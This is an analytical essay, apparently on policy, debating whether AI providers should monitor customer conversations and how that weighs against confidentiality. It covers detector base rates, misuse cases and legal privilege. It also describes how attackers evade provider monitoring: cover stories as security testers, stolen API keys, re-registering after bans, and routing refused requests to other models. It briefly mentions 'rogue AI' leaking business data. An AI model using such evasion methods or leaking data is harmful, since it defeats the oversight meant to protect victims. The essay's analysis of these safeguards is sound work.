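A provider that reviews each request and then discards it never has more evidence than the second row shows. One clue of this strength is almost useless, but fifteen would make most investigators suspicious.

The calculation works only if the clues are independent, meaning that within the malicious accounts, and within the innocent ones, seeing one clue doesn't change the chance of seeing another. But real clues tend to cluster. An engineer who protects a bank's network and asks about one software weakness will probably ask about a dozen more, all for work. If fifteen clues contain only as much information as three independent ones, the odds rise eightfold and the chance of guilt is about 0.08 percent. A provider that assumed independence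 would put it at 77 percent and would accuse a large share of security professionals.

Posing as a security tester exploits this by giving every suspicious task the same innocent explanation. A detector then needs a clue that the cover story does not explain. In the 2025 case, the pace and persistence of the work may have been such a clue.

A detector can also go wrong by counting suspicious requests and ignoring the rest, because it would then flag people for using the service a lot. Suppose the clue appears in 20 percent of attackers' requests and 10 percent of everyone else's. An account with ten clues in a hundred requests has the same rate as an average innocent account. Once the provider also counts the ninety clean requests as evidence of innocence, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker fall to about a fortieth of what they were before the provider saw any requests.

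### Premise 3: finding misuse prevents harm

Most flags are wrong when misuse is rare, as the earlier example with conversations showed. At the same error rates, a detector run on this illustration's 1,000,000 accounts would flag 90 of the 100 malicious ones and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about 8 percent of its flags would be right.

A flag of this kind still raises the chance that an account is malicious from 0.01 percent to 8 percent. That justifies a closer look, but not a ban or a call to the police. Suppose reviewers then examine all 1,090 flagged accounts, correctly clear 95 percent of the innocent ones, and mistakenly clear 10 percent of the malicious ones. That leaves 81 malicious and 50 innocent accounts, so about 62 percent of the accounts still under suspicion are malicious. Reaching that level of accuracy requires investigating about 1,000 customers who did nothing wrong.

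Even a correct flag prevents harm only if it comes early enough and somebody acts on it. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. But the attackers had broken into a handful of targets, and Anthropic found evidence suggesting that they had handed their access to other teams. Banning an account stops intruders from using it against the next target but does not remove them from networks they have already entered. A warning may help the victims lock them out.

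Anthropic can catch propaganda earlier because it sees the planning and writing before anything appears on social media. For example, it banned a French advertising company that had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Anthropic says it disrupted the network before the sites could build an audience. But it also says that influence operations often fail to find a real audience, so the ban may not be the only reason this one failed.

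Some bans had little effect. A consultant in Mali, working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on models installed on site, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya application returned within days of being banned, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

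The shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, is a harder case for this premise. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people there, most of them at a school, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had detected and banned her ChatGPT account the previous June but had not referred her to the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian policy clinic, says automated systems had flagged conversations describing scenarios of gun violence.

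OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Seek Your Sounds quotes that threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". She evaded the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had announced her name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive later apologised to the town for not alerting the police, DW reported.

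OpenAI's monitoring picked out the right person eight months in advance, and eight people still died. This alone doesn't show that OpenAI should report far more of its users, because nobody knows whether the police would have had grounds to act in June 2025, or whether a visit would have changed anything. OpenAI says it avoids over-enforcement partly because it can be distressing when police turn up at somebody's home. In the illustration above, reporting every flag would send the police to about eleven innocent people for each guilty one, while reporting only the flags that survived review would send them to fewer innocent people than guilty ones. A lower threshold is therefore easier to defend if a careful person reads the conversations first. Whether the law should require a warning is a separate question.

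The shooting is also less directly relevant to frontier models than the cyberattacks are. OpenAI was concerned about what the conversations revealed about the user, and nobody needs a frontier model to carry out a shooting. The shooting is an equally strong argument for monitoring weaker chatbots and many other online services.

Labs can report only the misuse they catch, so it is hard to say how often monitoring succeeds overall. In the illustration the detector misses ten malicious accounts, but a real provider doesn't know how many it misses. Anthropic also chose its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel, and says they are not typical misuse. Such cases show that monitoring sometimes works, but they can't be used to estimate the share of attacks it stops.

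The 2026 cases also do not test the models at the centre of the dispute. All the misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, apart from one case in which a company tried to copy a stronger model's abilities. Fable 5 went on sale on June 9, so it was available for less than three of the nine months the cases cover. The absence of other Fable cases could mean that its safeguards worked, that criminals had not had much time to misuse it, or that Anthropic missed some cases.

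Some evidence supports the first explanation. Anthropic reports that employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. But the cyber safeguards that degraded Zhipu's results act while the model is answering, so the case provides little evidence about whether the 30-day record catches attacks they miss.

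How often monitoring must succeed to be justified depends on the size of the harm. If it stops one attack in ten, and each attack would do $1 billion of damage, it saves an average of $100 million per attack. At the same success rate, monitoring for frauds that cost their victims $1,000 saves only $100 per fraud. A provider can therefore defend monitoring that usually fails if it is looking for something terrible, but would find it much harder to defend reading the same conversations to catch minor offences.

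### Premise 4: vetting cannot replace monitoring

Stolen credentials are the main weakness of vetting. A business customer's credential is usually an API key, a long password that a program sends with each request.

Criminals stole AI keys while breaking into companies, then used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack more organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic suspects they belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransom. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a stolen key, use computing that someone else pays for, and hide, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. The activist who attacked European political organisations ran the whole month-long campaign on stolen keys, mixing the requests in with the owners' own.

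METR, a well-known independent group that tests frontier models, also had a key stolen. The attacker used $600,000 worth of tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) over three weeks, according to The Hacker News' *Zero Trust for AI Agents Starts With Fixing Zero Visibility* (2026). METR would pass almost any vetting and be among the first candidates for an exempt tier.

An exempt tier might also attract thieves. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking criminal group took production keys from an AI vendor's test environment and then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It tried and failed to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Criminals willing to attack that many companies for a better model would presumably also value a key whose use nobody can see, especially if the provider reliably kept its promise not to look.

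Vetting may also fail to cover the people who actually use the model. The platform behind the chikungunya application served researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, and it used a zero-retention service to hide what they sent. After Anthropic closed the accounts it had found, the researchers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. People whom Anthropic would have turned away were, in effect, using an exemption meant for business customers.

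One reply is that providers should deal with stolen keys through better security. They could tie a key to the customer's own machines, limit spending, and alert the customer when usage jumps. An extra $600,000 should be visible on an invoice without anyone reading a prompt. This is a strong reply, and Anthropic itself uses account data of this kind to find networks of fake customers. But checking patterns of use is also monitoring, so the reply doesn't support the idea that vetting is enough. Still, theft seems to be a better reason for watching volumes, times and locations than for reading content. Content matters more against a thief who uses little and blends in with the owner's traffic.

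Another reply is that monitoring vetted customers could mostly flag honest ones. Suppose vetting reduces malicious accounts from 100 per million to one per million. The same detector as before would then produce about 1,000 false flags for each true one. One could reasonably say that monitoring these customers invades their privacy for almost no benefit.

Key theft limits how far vetting can lower that number. If thieves hold working keys to 100 in every million vetted accounts, 8 percent of the flags are again correct, even if every customer is honest. The case for monitoring vetted customers depends heavily on how often their keys are stolen. A provider that wanted to exempt them would need to know this rate, and could probably reduce it by setting strict rules on how exempt customers store their keys.

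Monitoring can't replace vetting either, especially in biology, where a request about a toxin can look the same whether it comes from someone developing a painkiller or a weapon. The Next Web reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the judgement "an incredibly nuanced situation". Anthropic concludes that it needs both programmes that check who its users are and what institutions they belong to, and a stored record of what they do. In the earlier calculation, vetting sets the starting odds, which monitoring then changes as clues arrive.

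### Premise 5: no equal help from open-weight models

An attacker banned by OpenAI or Anthropic can download an open-weight model and carry on in private. The model's developer can't monitor that copy, withdraw it or suspend the user. If open-weight models were as good as closed ones, monitoring everyone would expose honest customers' documents while serious criminals used open-weight models instead.

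The best open-weight models are not yet as good at hacking as the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that they trailed by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI compared the models on 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the comparison on simulated attacks weaker because it has fewer of them, and thinks its set-up may slightly underestimate what the open-weight models can do.

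The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long run cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a somewhat weaker open-weight model. If an attacker can keep trying after many failures, a low price may make up for some of the difference in ability.

Later results fit AISI's estimate. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and has since released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint study by AISI and the American government's testing centre, found it significantly below the most recent frontier models. TechInformed notes that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations during the tests. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap mainly to reliability on long operations, and less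 to basic knowledge of security. On one of Irregular's test suites, every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had also solved parts of it by the time of the assessment.

Premise 5 is therefore true for the strongest models, but the advantage lasts only months. Those months can still be useful. AISI describes them as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

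Attackers' behaviour suggests that they notice the difference. Anthropic's cases include people who used false identities, stolen keys and foreign servers to get access to Claude, although they could have downloaded another model for free. This is only partial evidence, since running a very large model takes expensive hardware and a stolen key comes with free computing. Some users also had another model ready. The chikungunya platform's developer built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and a Chinese researcher who used Claude to write air-defence targeting software ran a second model on an internal network.

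The premise fails for misuse that does not need a frontier model. Open-weight models can write scam messages and propaganda well enough that banning the people who produce them mostly leads them to use other models. A ban may still make their work slower or more expensive, but this kind of misuse supports the argument for monitoring everyone much less than attacks that require the best models do.

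The size of the gap may itself depend on monitoring. Developers can narrow it by distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to copy Claude's reasoning for Alibaba's Qwen models. It accuses Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.2, of similar copying. Three US security agencies made the same charge against Chinese companies in a joint advisory, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Beijing has rejected the claims. According to The Decoder, the Kimi K3 results lend the allegations some support.

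If Anthropic is right about the copying, unmonitored access to a frontier model would help rivals catch up, including some that publish their weights. An exempt customer, or someone who stole its key, could collect millions of answers with less risk of discovery. The copied model would not have the original's safeguards, and once its weights were public, anyone could use it unobserved. A provider could guard against this without reading the content, for instance by limiting each exempt account's usage.

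The same gap limits how long the argument for monitoring any particular model holds. Fable 5 was six months old in December 2026, so if the lag is four to seven months, open-weight models were by then close to matching it at hacking. Anthropic still required a stored record of its use by most business customers. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in the spring of 2026, so Fable 5's lead may last longer. But if the lag holds, open-weight models able to beat Zero Energy should appear by about the middle of 2027. Monitoring GPT-6.2 Astra for cyberattacks would then prevent much less than it does now, and OpenAI would need a different reason to continue.

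## The argument for confidential use, premise by premise

Monitoring has a price even when it catches attackers, and honest users pay most of it. The argument for letting people use AI in confidence is about that price. It has four premises:

1. People and organisations need to think, draft and seek advice in confidence, and the law obliges some of them to.
2. People ask different things when they know they may have an audience.
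3. Courts, police and thieves put stored records to uses for which nobody collected them.
4. The provider that does the watching has interests of its own.

Unlike the argument for monitoring everyone, this one can still hold if a premise fails, because it claims that people need confidentiality and gives several separate reasons to think monitoring damages it. But those reasons support different remedies. Someone who worries about lawsuits wants the provider to store less, while someone who distrusts the provider may accept a full record as long as another party holds it.

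### Premise 1: the need for confidentiality

Many people now take private matters to a chatbot. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), 47 percent of the 300 American ChatGPT users surveyed said they had discussed health with it, 35 percent their finances and 13 percent legal questions. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, about a third of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they keep from other people. The sample was 1,944 American adults from an online panel (PPC Land, 2026). DuckDuckGo ran the survey itself and offers a private chatbot service, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

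Some of this talk probably does people good. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) point out in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* that mental-health experts often recommend sharing thoughts and feelings with someone because it can reduce stress and prompt reflection. They add that fear of judgement can hold people back.

Organisations have other reasons for secrecy. Law firms and banks must keep their clients' information confidential, and may break the law if they let the wrong person read a file. Some information also loses its value once an outsider has it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test for AI, keeps some of its questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, the foundation declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 in June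 2026 because the tests would have exposed those questions.

None of this shows that anyone needs to keep information secret from a machine. Lawyers send client documents through email services whose spam filters scan every message. A duty of confidentiality usually requires controlling who learns something, and if a classifier discards the text after checking it, nobody has learned anything. The law also doesn't protect every confidence users would like it to. In the Heppner case, an American judge declined to treat a defendant's exchanges with an AI system as privileged.

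A critic could add that nobody needs a frontier model to think in private, since people can write on paper or run an open-weight model on their own computer. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to sort out her thoughts, but a poor one for someone who needs the best available advice about a tumour or a lawsuit. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that companies running open models themselves need more technical expertise and may give up performance in areas such as coding and financial analysis. Most patients, unlike a bank, can't hire people with that expertise.

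Premise 1 is true, then, but taken alone it supports secrecy from people much more than secrecy from software.

### Premise 2: an audience changes what people ask

Lawyers and social scientists speak of a chilling effect when people give up something lawful for fear of the consequences. It is hard to measure because there is no record of the questions people decide not to ask. In June 2013, journalists published documents leaked by Edward Snowden about PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency obtained data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. The programme had run for years, but most people learned of it within days, so researchers could compare what people read and searched for before and after the disclosure.

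Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, took 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security lists under terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 and fitted this model:

views = β₀ + β₁ × (months since the start) + β₂ × (1 after the news, 0 before) + β₃ × (months since the news) + error

Here β₁ is the trend before the news, β₂ the sudden change when the news broke, and β₃ the change in the trend afterwards. Monthly views immediately dropped by 995,085, about a third of the May 2013 total. The article on Hamas distorted that figure, because readers had rushed to it during the Gaza wars of November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the drop was 24 percent, and monthly views went from rising by 41,421 each month to falling by 26,092.

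English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15 percent of its views that month, so views of the sensitive articles fell by about 11 percent relative to the site (0.76 / 0.85 ≈ 0.89). Penney checked 25 articles connected with domestic security agencies, which a nervous reader would have less reason to avoid, and found no statistically significant drop.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that Penney counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That could explain part of the long decline, especially since his figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all platforms, but it does not easily explain a sudden fall in one month.

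*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) tracked 282 Google search terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Nearly 6,000 online raters each judged how likely one term was to get the searcher into trouble. Searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by roughly 10 percent across the eleven countries. Tucker's summary of an earlier version, published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), put the fall within the United States at about 5 percent. Tucker had expected no effect. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personal subjects such as eating disorders, which are of little obvious interest to an intelligence agency.

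Both studies observed people during a scandal about a government. People may worry much less about an AI company that looks for cyberattacks and says so in its terms. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, published in 2026, reports an experiment closer to everyday conditions. Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users a notification and a news article every few days, 19 times in all. Each time, they randomized whether the pair mentioned data tracking. For example, some participants might read about abortion bans in American states, while others read about women deleting period-tracking apps because of those bans.

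After reading the tracking version of an article, people's comfort with sharing an opinion online was 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for the topic were 13 percent lower, and the odds that they would disclose something personal about it were 23 percent lower. These effects are small, and people who got more of the tracking articles over the six weeks were not reliably less comfortable than people who got fewer. The articles also changed how closely participants thought others were watching them online by only 0.04 points. Part of the discomfort may therefore have come from the particular danger in each story, such as prosecution for an abortion, and not from surveillance in general.

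There is less evidence about AI users, but most of it supports the same conclusion. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), a study of people who share one AI account, describes users who avoid certain topics or write more formally because someone else on the account might read their prompts. Some felt more self-conscious with siblings and close friends than with strangers. A provider's reviewer is a stranger, so embarrassment may matter less than fear of what the reviewer could do.

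In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), several participants who had tried a privacy tool inside a chatbot said it made them more careful, and one had started to remove or fake personal details. *PrivacySIM* (2026) uses data on 277 chatbot users. Those who ran a model on their own machine reported sharing more in most categories. This is only a correlation, and people with more to confide may be more likely to set up their own model.

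But people tell chatbots their secrets anyway. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82 percent of respondents rated their chats as sensitive or highly sensitive, and nearly half had discussed their health, even though respondents on average doubted that the chats would stay private. The survey covers what people did discuss, though, so it can't show what they left out. Many people also don't know how their chats are used. PPC Land reports that most of DuckDuckGo's respondents were unaware that most services train on conversations by default.

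Monitoring is meant partly to deter would-be poisoners, so its chilling effect does harm only when it stops people from asking lawful questions. Even a small effect adds up. If 5 percent of a million innocent users each held back one question, 50,000 lawful questions would go unasked. Most of them wouldn't matter much, but a few would be about a lump in a breast or a violent husband.

Chilling effects are still an awkward argument for confidentiality, because they depend on what users believe. Cox and colleagues had people chat with a bot that introduced itself either as a companion who would remember them or as a friendly stranger who would not. When the first conversation was about loneliness, people felt more comfortable with the stranger. Yet the researchers logged every word from both groups, although they did not read the content.

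A true promise of privacy can also fail to make people more candid. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports an experiment in Kazakhstan in which reminding people of government surveillance cut their answers to sensitive questions by about three percentage points, while assuring them that encryption protected their answers had no detectable effect. If candour were all that mattered, a convincing lie about privacy would be as good as real privacy, so the case for real privacy has to rest on what happens to the records and who holds them.

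### Premise 3: records outlive their purpose

In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats for *The New York Times*'s copyright suit, including conversations that users had deleted. The users were not parties to the suit, but their requests for help with things like a letter or a rash became possible evidence about whether ChatGPT reproduces newspaper articles.

The logs were still in dispute a year later. On July 9, 2026, the *Times*, the *Daily News* and other news organisations asked a federal judge to sanction OpenAI (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). They accused the company of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing, for two years, tools for finding their content in its training data and in ChatGPT's answers (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI rejected the accusations and cited the need to protect its users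 (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026). In early November the publishers, who claim rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a full trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

A cautious user would want OpenAI to delete old chats, but in this lawsuit OpenAI was accused of doing so. That weakens the most natural defence of stored records, that providers keep them only briefly. A 30-day limit does help against theft, because a thief who copies the store gets about a sixtieth of what a five-year store would hold. But a court can suspend the limit, and it will do so precisely when somebody wants the records.

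OpenAI says the order did not affect its zero-retention customers. Keeping logs on the customer's own servers is a less certain protection. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither lab has said whether a court could obtain those records in a suit against the lab.

Police may also want the records, and DuckDuckGo warns that AI companies may share conversations with law enforcement. A warrant for one suspect's chats is much like a warrant to search a desk. It would be more troubling if police had no suspect and asked a provider to identify everyone in a town whose chats included questions about a certain poison. Most of those people would be gardeners, novelists and worried parents. Police could not make such a request about diaries, because no one keeps a searchable copy of them all.

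A provider may also disclose what it knows about a user without being asked. OpenAI apologised for not reporting the Tumbler Ridge killer, and it will probably report sooner next time. Whether or not that saves lives, it makes the record more dangerous to people whom a classifier has wrongly flagged.

Stored chats can also leak. Tran and colleagues report that WotNot, a chatbot provider, left more than 340,000 private chat logs on an unprotected cloud system in 2024. In August 2025, researchers discovered that Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations that users had inadvertently shared, some containing passport numbers and medical records. Neither case involved the logs that frontier labs keep to find misuse, and the ChatGPT conversations got out through a sharing feature. The cases are therefore better evidence of how sensitive chat logs are than of how likely a lab is to leak them. Another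 worry, from the encryption debates, is that a thief may steal the access built for inspectors.

ChatGPT keeps conversations largely because people like to return to them, so a court could still demand them if the lab stopped looking for misuse. For consumers, premise 3 is therefore mainly an argument for easier deletion. It is a direct argument against monitoring only where the provider would otherwise keep nothing, as with the businesses that lost zero data retention on Fable 5. It also doesn't apply to classifiers that make no record.

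Some unplanned uses are good, as when a chat log might clear an innocent defendant, but users don't seem to judge such uses by how worthy they are. Tran and colleagues gave each respondent 30 imaginary cases in which somebody passed on the respondent's chats. It made no detectable difference whether the purpose was advertising or fighting terrorism, or whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company. Respondents minded less if someone had first anonymized the chats or removed identifying details, or if they had given informed consent, a choice users don't have under a preservation order.

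### Premise 4: the provider's own interests

In July 2026 two chief executives, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir, warned businesses against relying on the frontier labs. Forlini quotes Nadella as saying, "You essentially pay for intelligence twice," once in money and again in the proprietary knowledge that a company must reveal to get useful answers. Some executives fear that their methods will reach competitors through a future model, or that OpenAI or Anthropic will build a rival product.

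The labs reply that they do not train on enterprise data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic collect metadata, meaning data about how customers use the service. OpenAI says it uses the metadata to understand how people use its products, and Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises it. Neither trains models on it. But metadata can still be commercially useful. A lab that noticed thousands of insurers sending it long documents at the end of every month would have a good idea for its next product without reading the documents.

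Nadella also has an interest. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models from its own cloud, so companies that take his warning seriously are likely customers. And a lab's motive to take secrets is not evidence that it has taken any. Labs have a strong reason to keep their promise, because a lab caught training on a bank's files would face lawsuits and lose the customers it most wants to win.

Customers still have to take that promise largely on trust. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, neither lab had published an independent audit of its new monitoring design when both previewed their plans.

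A provider's interests can also affect what it treats as misuse. There are good safety reasons to stop distillation, but doing so also protects Anthropic from competitors, and an outsider can't easily tell which motive decided a given ban. When a customer pays a great deal, the provider is tempted to explain the flags away instead. More secrecy for the customer would solve neither problem, but it would help with both if someone other than the provider held a record, or if an auditor could see how the provider uses its own.

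### A diary, a consultant and a hired worker

These premises apply to some uses of AI far more than to others. A warehouse manager, for example, might be convinced that a supplier is cheating her company.

One evening she writes in her diary that she would love to break into the supplier's computers and find the real invoices. A diary can't give her instructions or carry out the break-in. Hardly anyone would accept a rule that let a company read diaries to check for planned crimes, even if it occasionally caught a criminal.

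The next day she asks a security consultant how a person might get in. If he tells her, she gains an ability the diary could not have given her. But he also now knows what she is thinking about. He may owe her discretion, but he can ask what she is up to, refuse to help, or warn someone if he believes she means it.

Finally she hires a man to break in, and he copies the supplier's files. The supplier is now a victim, and never agreed to keep her secret. She may still have a claim to privacy about her suspicions and her company's accounts, but not about the break-in.

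People often use a chatbot like a diary, to think aloud. The two feel alike to the user, but a chatbot answers, and the danger may lie in its answer. Chatbot users are also worse off than diarists when a court seeks their records. A court normally has to demand a diary from its owner, who can hire a lawyer and object, whereas the order in the *Times* case went to OpenAI.

The consultant is a better model for most conversations, but the comparison poses a problem for anyone who wants strictly unmonitored access. Professional confidentiality has always involved a person with a conscience who hears the secret. An AI system may refuse the manager's request, but if nobody monitors it, no one else will know that she asked. She would have more secrecy than any human adviser could give her, so the tradition of confidential advice can't by itself justify unmonitored access. To match the consultant,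 the system would need some way for a responsible person to learn of a grave and credible danger.

But a monitored chatbot can be a much worse confidant than the consultant. He rarely discloses what a client has told him, and does so after talking to her and forming a view of her character. He doesn't keep a transcript of everything his clients say. Most of the people a classifier flags may be innocent. Copying the consultant would mean reserving disclosure for the gravest cases and having a person with good judgement review them before anyone acts.

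### How far the claim weakens when a model acts

A user's claim to confidentiality weakens when the model's work reaches people who have not agreed to it, whether through a network connection, a payment or a message. An AI agent resembles the hired worker, but using one does not by itself weaken the claim. If an agent sorts a widow's letters on her own computer, it affects nobody else, and her claim to privacy is about as strong as the diarist's. The fake suitors on dating apps only talked, but they deceived thousands of people.

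When an agent acts on outside systems, the people at the other end already see part of what happens. A supplier's server records an intruder's connection, and a shop knows what an agent bought. Recording these actions therefore exposes less secret information than recording the user's prompts and files would. A provider could log the agent's connections, payments and messages without logging the instructions and documents behind them.

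Such a log would still reveal a lot, because outward actions include booking an appointment at a cancer clinic or emailing a divorce lawyer. Agents also need access to more information than chatbots do. In a survey by Tran and colleagues, respondents were on average unwilling to give a chatbot access to their email, search history or device, even in exchange for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. That answer is limited evidence, since the same people discussed their health with a service they did not trust. But an agent that manages an inbox reads messages from friends, doctors and colleagues who did not choose to use it, so a complete record of its work would invade the privacy of far more people than a record of its owner's chats. An agent's ability to act gives other people a stronger reason to monitor it, but also makes careless monitoring more harmful.

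Companies have their own reason to want a record of an AI's actions. Forlini reports that recent incidents with "rogue AI" have heightened fears that a model will collect or publish a business's data without permission. A law firm that wants nobody to read its drafts could reasonably ask for drafting that leaves no record with the provider, and for a log of every connection its agents make outside the firm, so that it can see where they sent the drafts.

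Dividing the record in this way leaves a gap. The warehouse manager could ask the model only to write the program for the break-in, then run it herself. The log of the agent's actions would be empty, and all the evidence would be in the conversation. As models get better at writing attacks that work on the first try, conversations about attacks become less like talks with a consultant, and keeping them completely secret becomes harder to defend.

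## Legal privilege, the crime-fraud exception and talks with an AI

If the warehouse manager had asked a lawyer instead of a security consultant, two legal rules would have protected the conversation. The duty of confidentiality forbids the lawyer to tell other people almost anything he learns while working for her. Privilege, which is narrower, lets her refuse to reveal what she and the lawyer said to each other, and stop him from revealing it, when a court or an opponent demands it as evidence. An accountant usually owes his clients confidentiality too, but American federal courts generally recognize no matching privilege, so they can order him to testify about what his clients told him.

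A lawyer hears the client's whole question, may ask why she wants to know, and must refuse if she wants help with a crime. Privilege only limits what courts can demand afterwards. So a bank that wants its use of AI to be as confidential as a talk with its lawyers has little reason to object to a classifier screening its conversations.

### Wigmore's four conditions

John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of the law of evidence, proposed early in the twentieth century that courts should protect a communication only if it meets four conditions:

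1. The people talking trust that nobody will disclose what they say.
2. Their relationship cannot work properly without that confidence.
3. The community thinks the relationship deserves careful support.
4. Disclosure would harm the relationship more than it would help the court reach the right result.

Canadian judges still apply these conditions case by case. American judges mostly recognize privileges for whole categories of relationship, but the conditions are a useful test for a proposed new privilege.

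Users' trust that nobody will disclose a chat depends partly on the provider's terms, and judges disagree about how much those terms matter. In *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado (Dominguez Braswell, 2026) found it reasonable to expect some privacy when using a chatbot, even if a company stores the conversation. She pointed out that Google hosts millions of people's email, and that nobody thinks they have given up all confidentiality by using it. But the ChatGPT users Tran and colleagues surveyed doubted, on average, that their chats would stay private. A bank with a zero-retention contract has better grounds than those users to trust that its chats won't be disclosed.

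It is harder to show that talks with an AI need confidentiality to work. Robbins notes in *Against an AI Privilege* that the US Supreme Court recognized a psychotherapy privilege in 1996 after looking at clinical opinion and state law, and that nearly every state already had such a privilege. No similar body of clinical opinion and state law exists for AI, and the chilling effects researchers have measured are mostly small.

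There is no single relationship for the community to support, because people use the same chatbot for questions about tumours, recipes and school essays. Some particular uses have a better claim to protection. Dominguez Braswell argues that people who can't afford a lawyer have to be both party and advocate, and that AI may make this manageable for the first time.

The balance between harm and benefit varies even more from case to case. In the *Times* suit, most of the users whose chats OpenAI had to produce had no connection with the dispute. But the chats are central to the suits that victims, their families and the government of British Columbia have brought against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of the killer's chat logs, withholding only narrow parts, chiefly advice on weapons and explosives. According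 to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the judge said that a central issue was how ChatGPT had answered someone who described herself as a minor with mental-health problems.

That order concerned public access to the logs, which is a separate question from privilege. But if the killer had told a lawyer about her past, the lawyer would normally still have to keep it secret, because the Supreme Court held in 1998 that attorney-client privilege survives the client's death.

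### When a professional may or must speak

The exceptions to lawyers' duty of confidentiality are a ready-made list of reasons for opening a confidential record. Rule 1.6(b) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states adopt with changes, lets lawyers reveal what they reasonably believe necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. They may also reveal information to prevent a client's crime or fraud that is reasonably certain to cause substantial financial loss, or to repair the loss afterwards, but only if the client used their services to further the crime or fraud. The remaining exceptions mostly cover practical needs, such as getting ethics advice, checking for conflicts of interest, defending against a client's accusations, or obeying a court order.

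The manager's lawyer has to keep quiet if she merely says that she would love to break in. But if she gets him to draft a contract that will put her accomplice inside the supplier's building, the Model Rules allow him, but don't require him, to warn the supplier when serious loss is reasonably certain. Some states, including New Jersey, require lawyers to report certain planned crimes.

OpenAI's threshold in the Tumbler Ridge case was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. This requires less certainty than the rule for lawyers, but it is stricter about timing. Under the official comment to the Model Rules, a lawyer may disclose a present and substantial threat even if the harm would come later. A plan for a shooting eight months away could therefore fail OpenAI's test because the harm isn't imminent, even though a lawyer could report it to the police.

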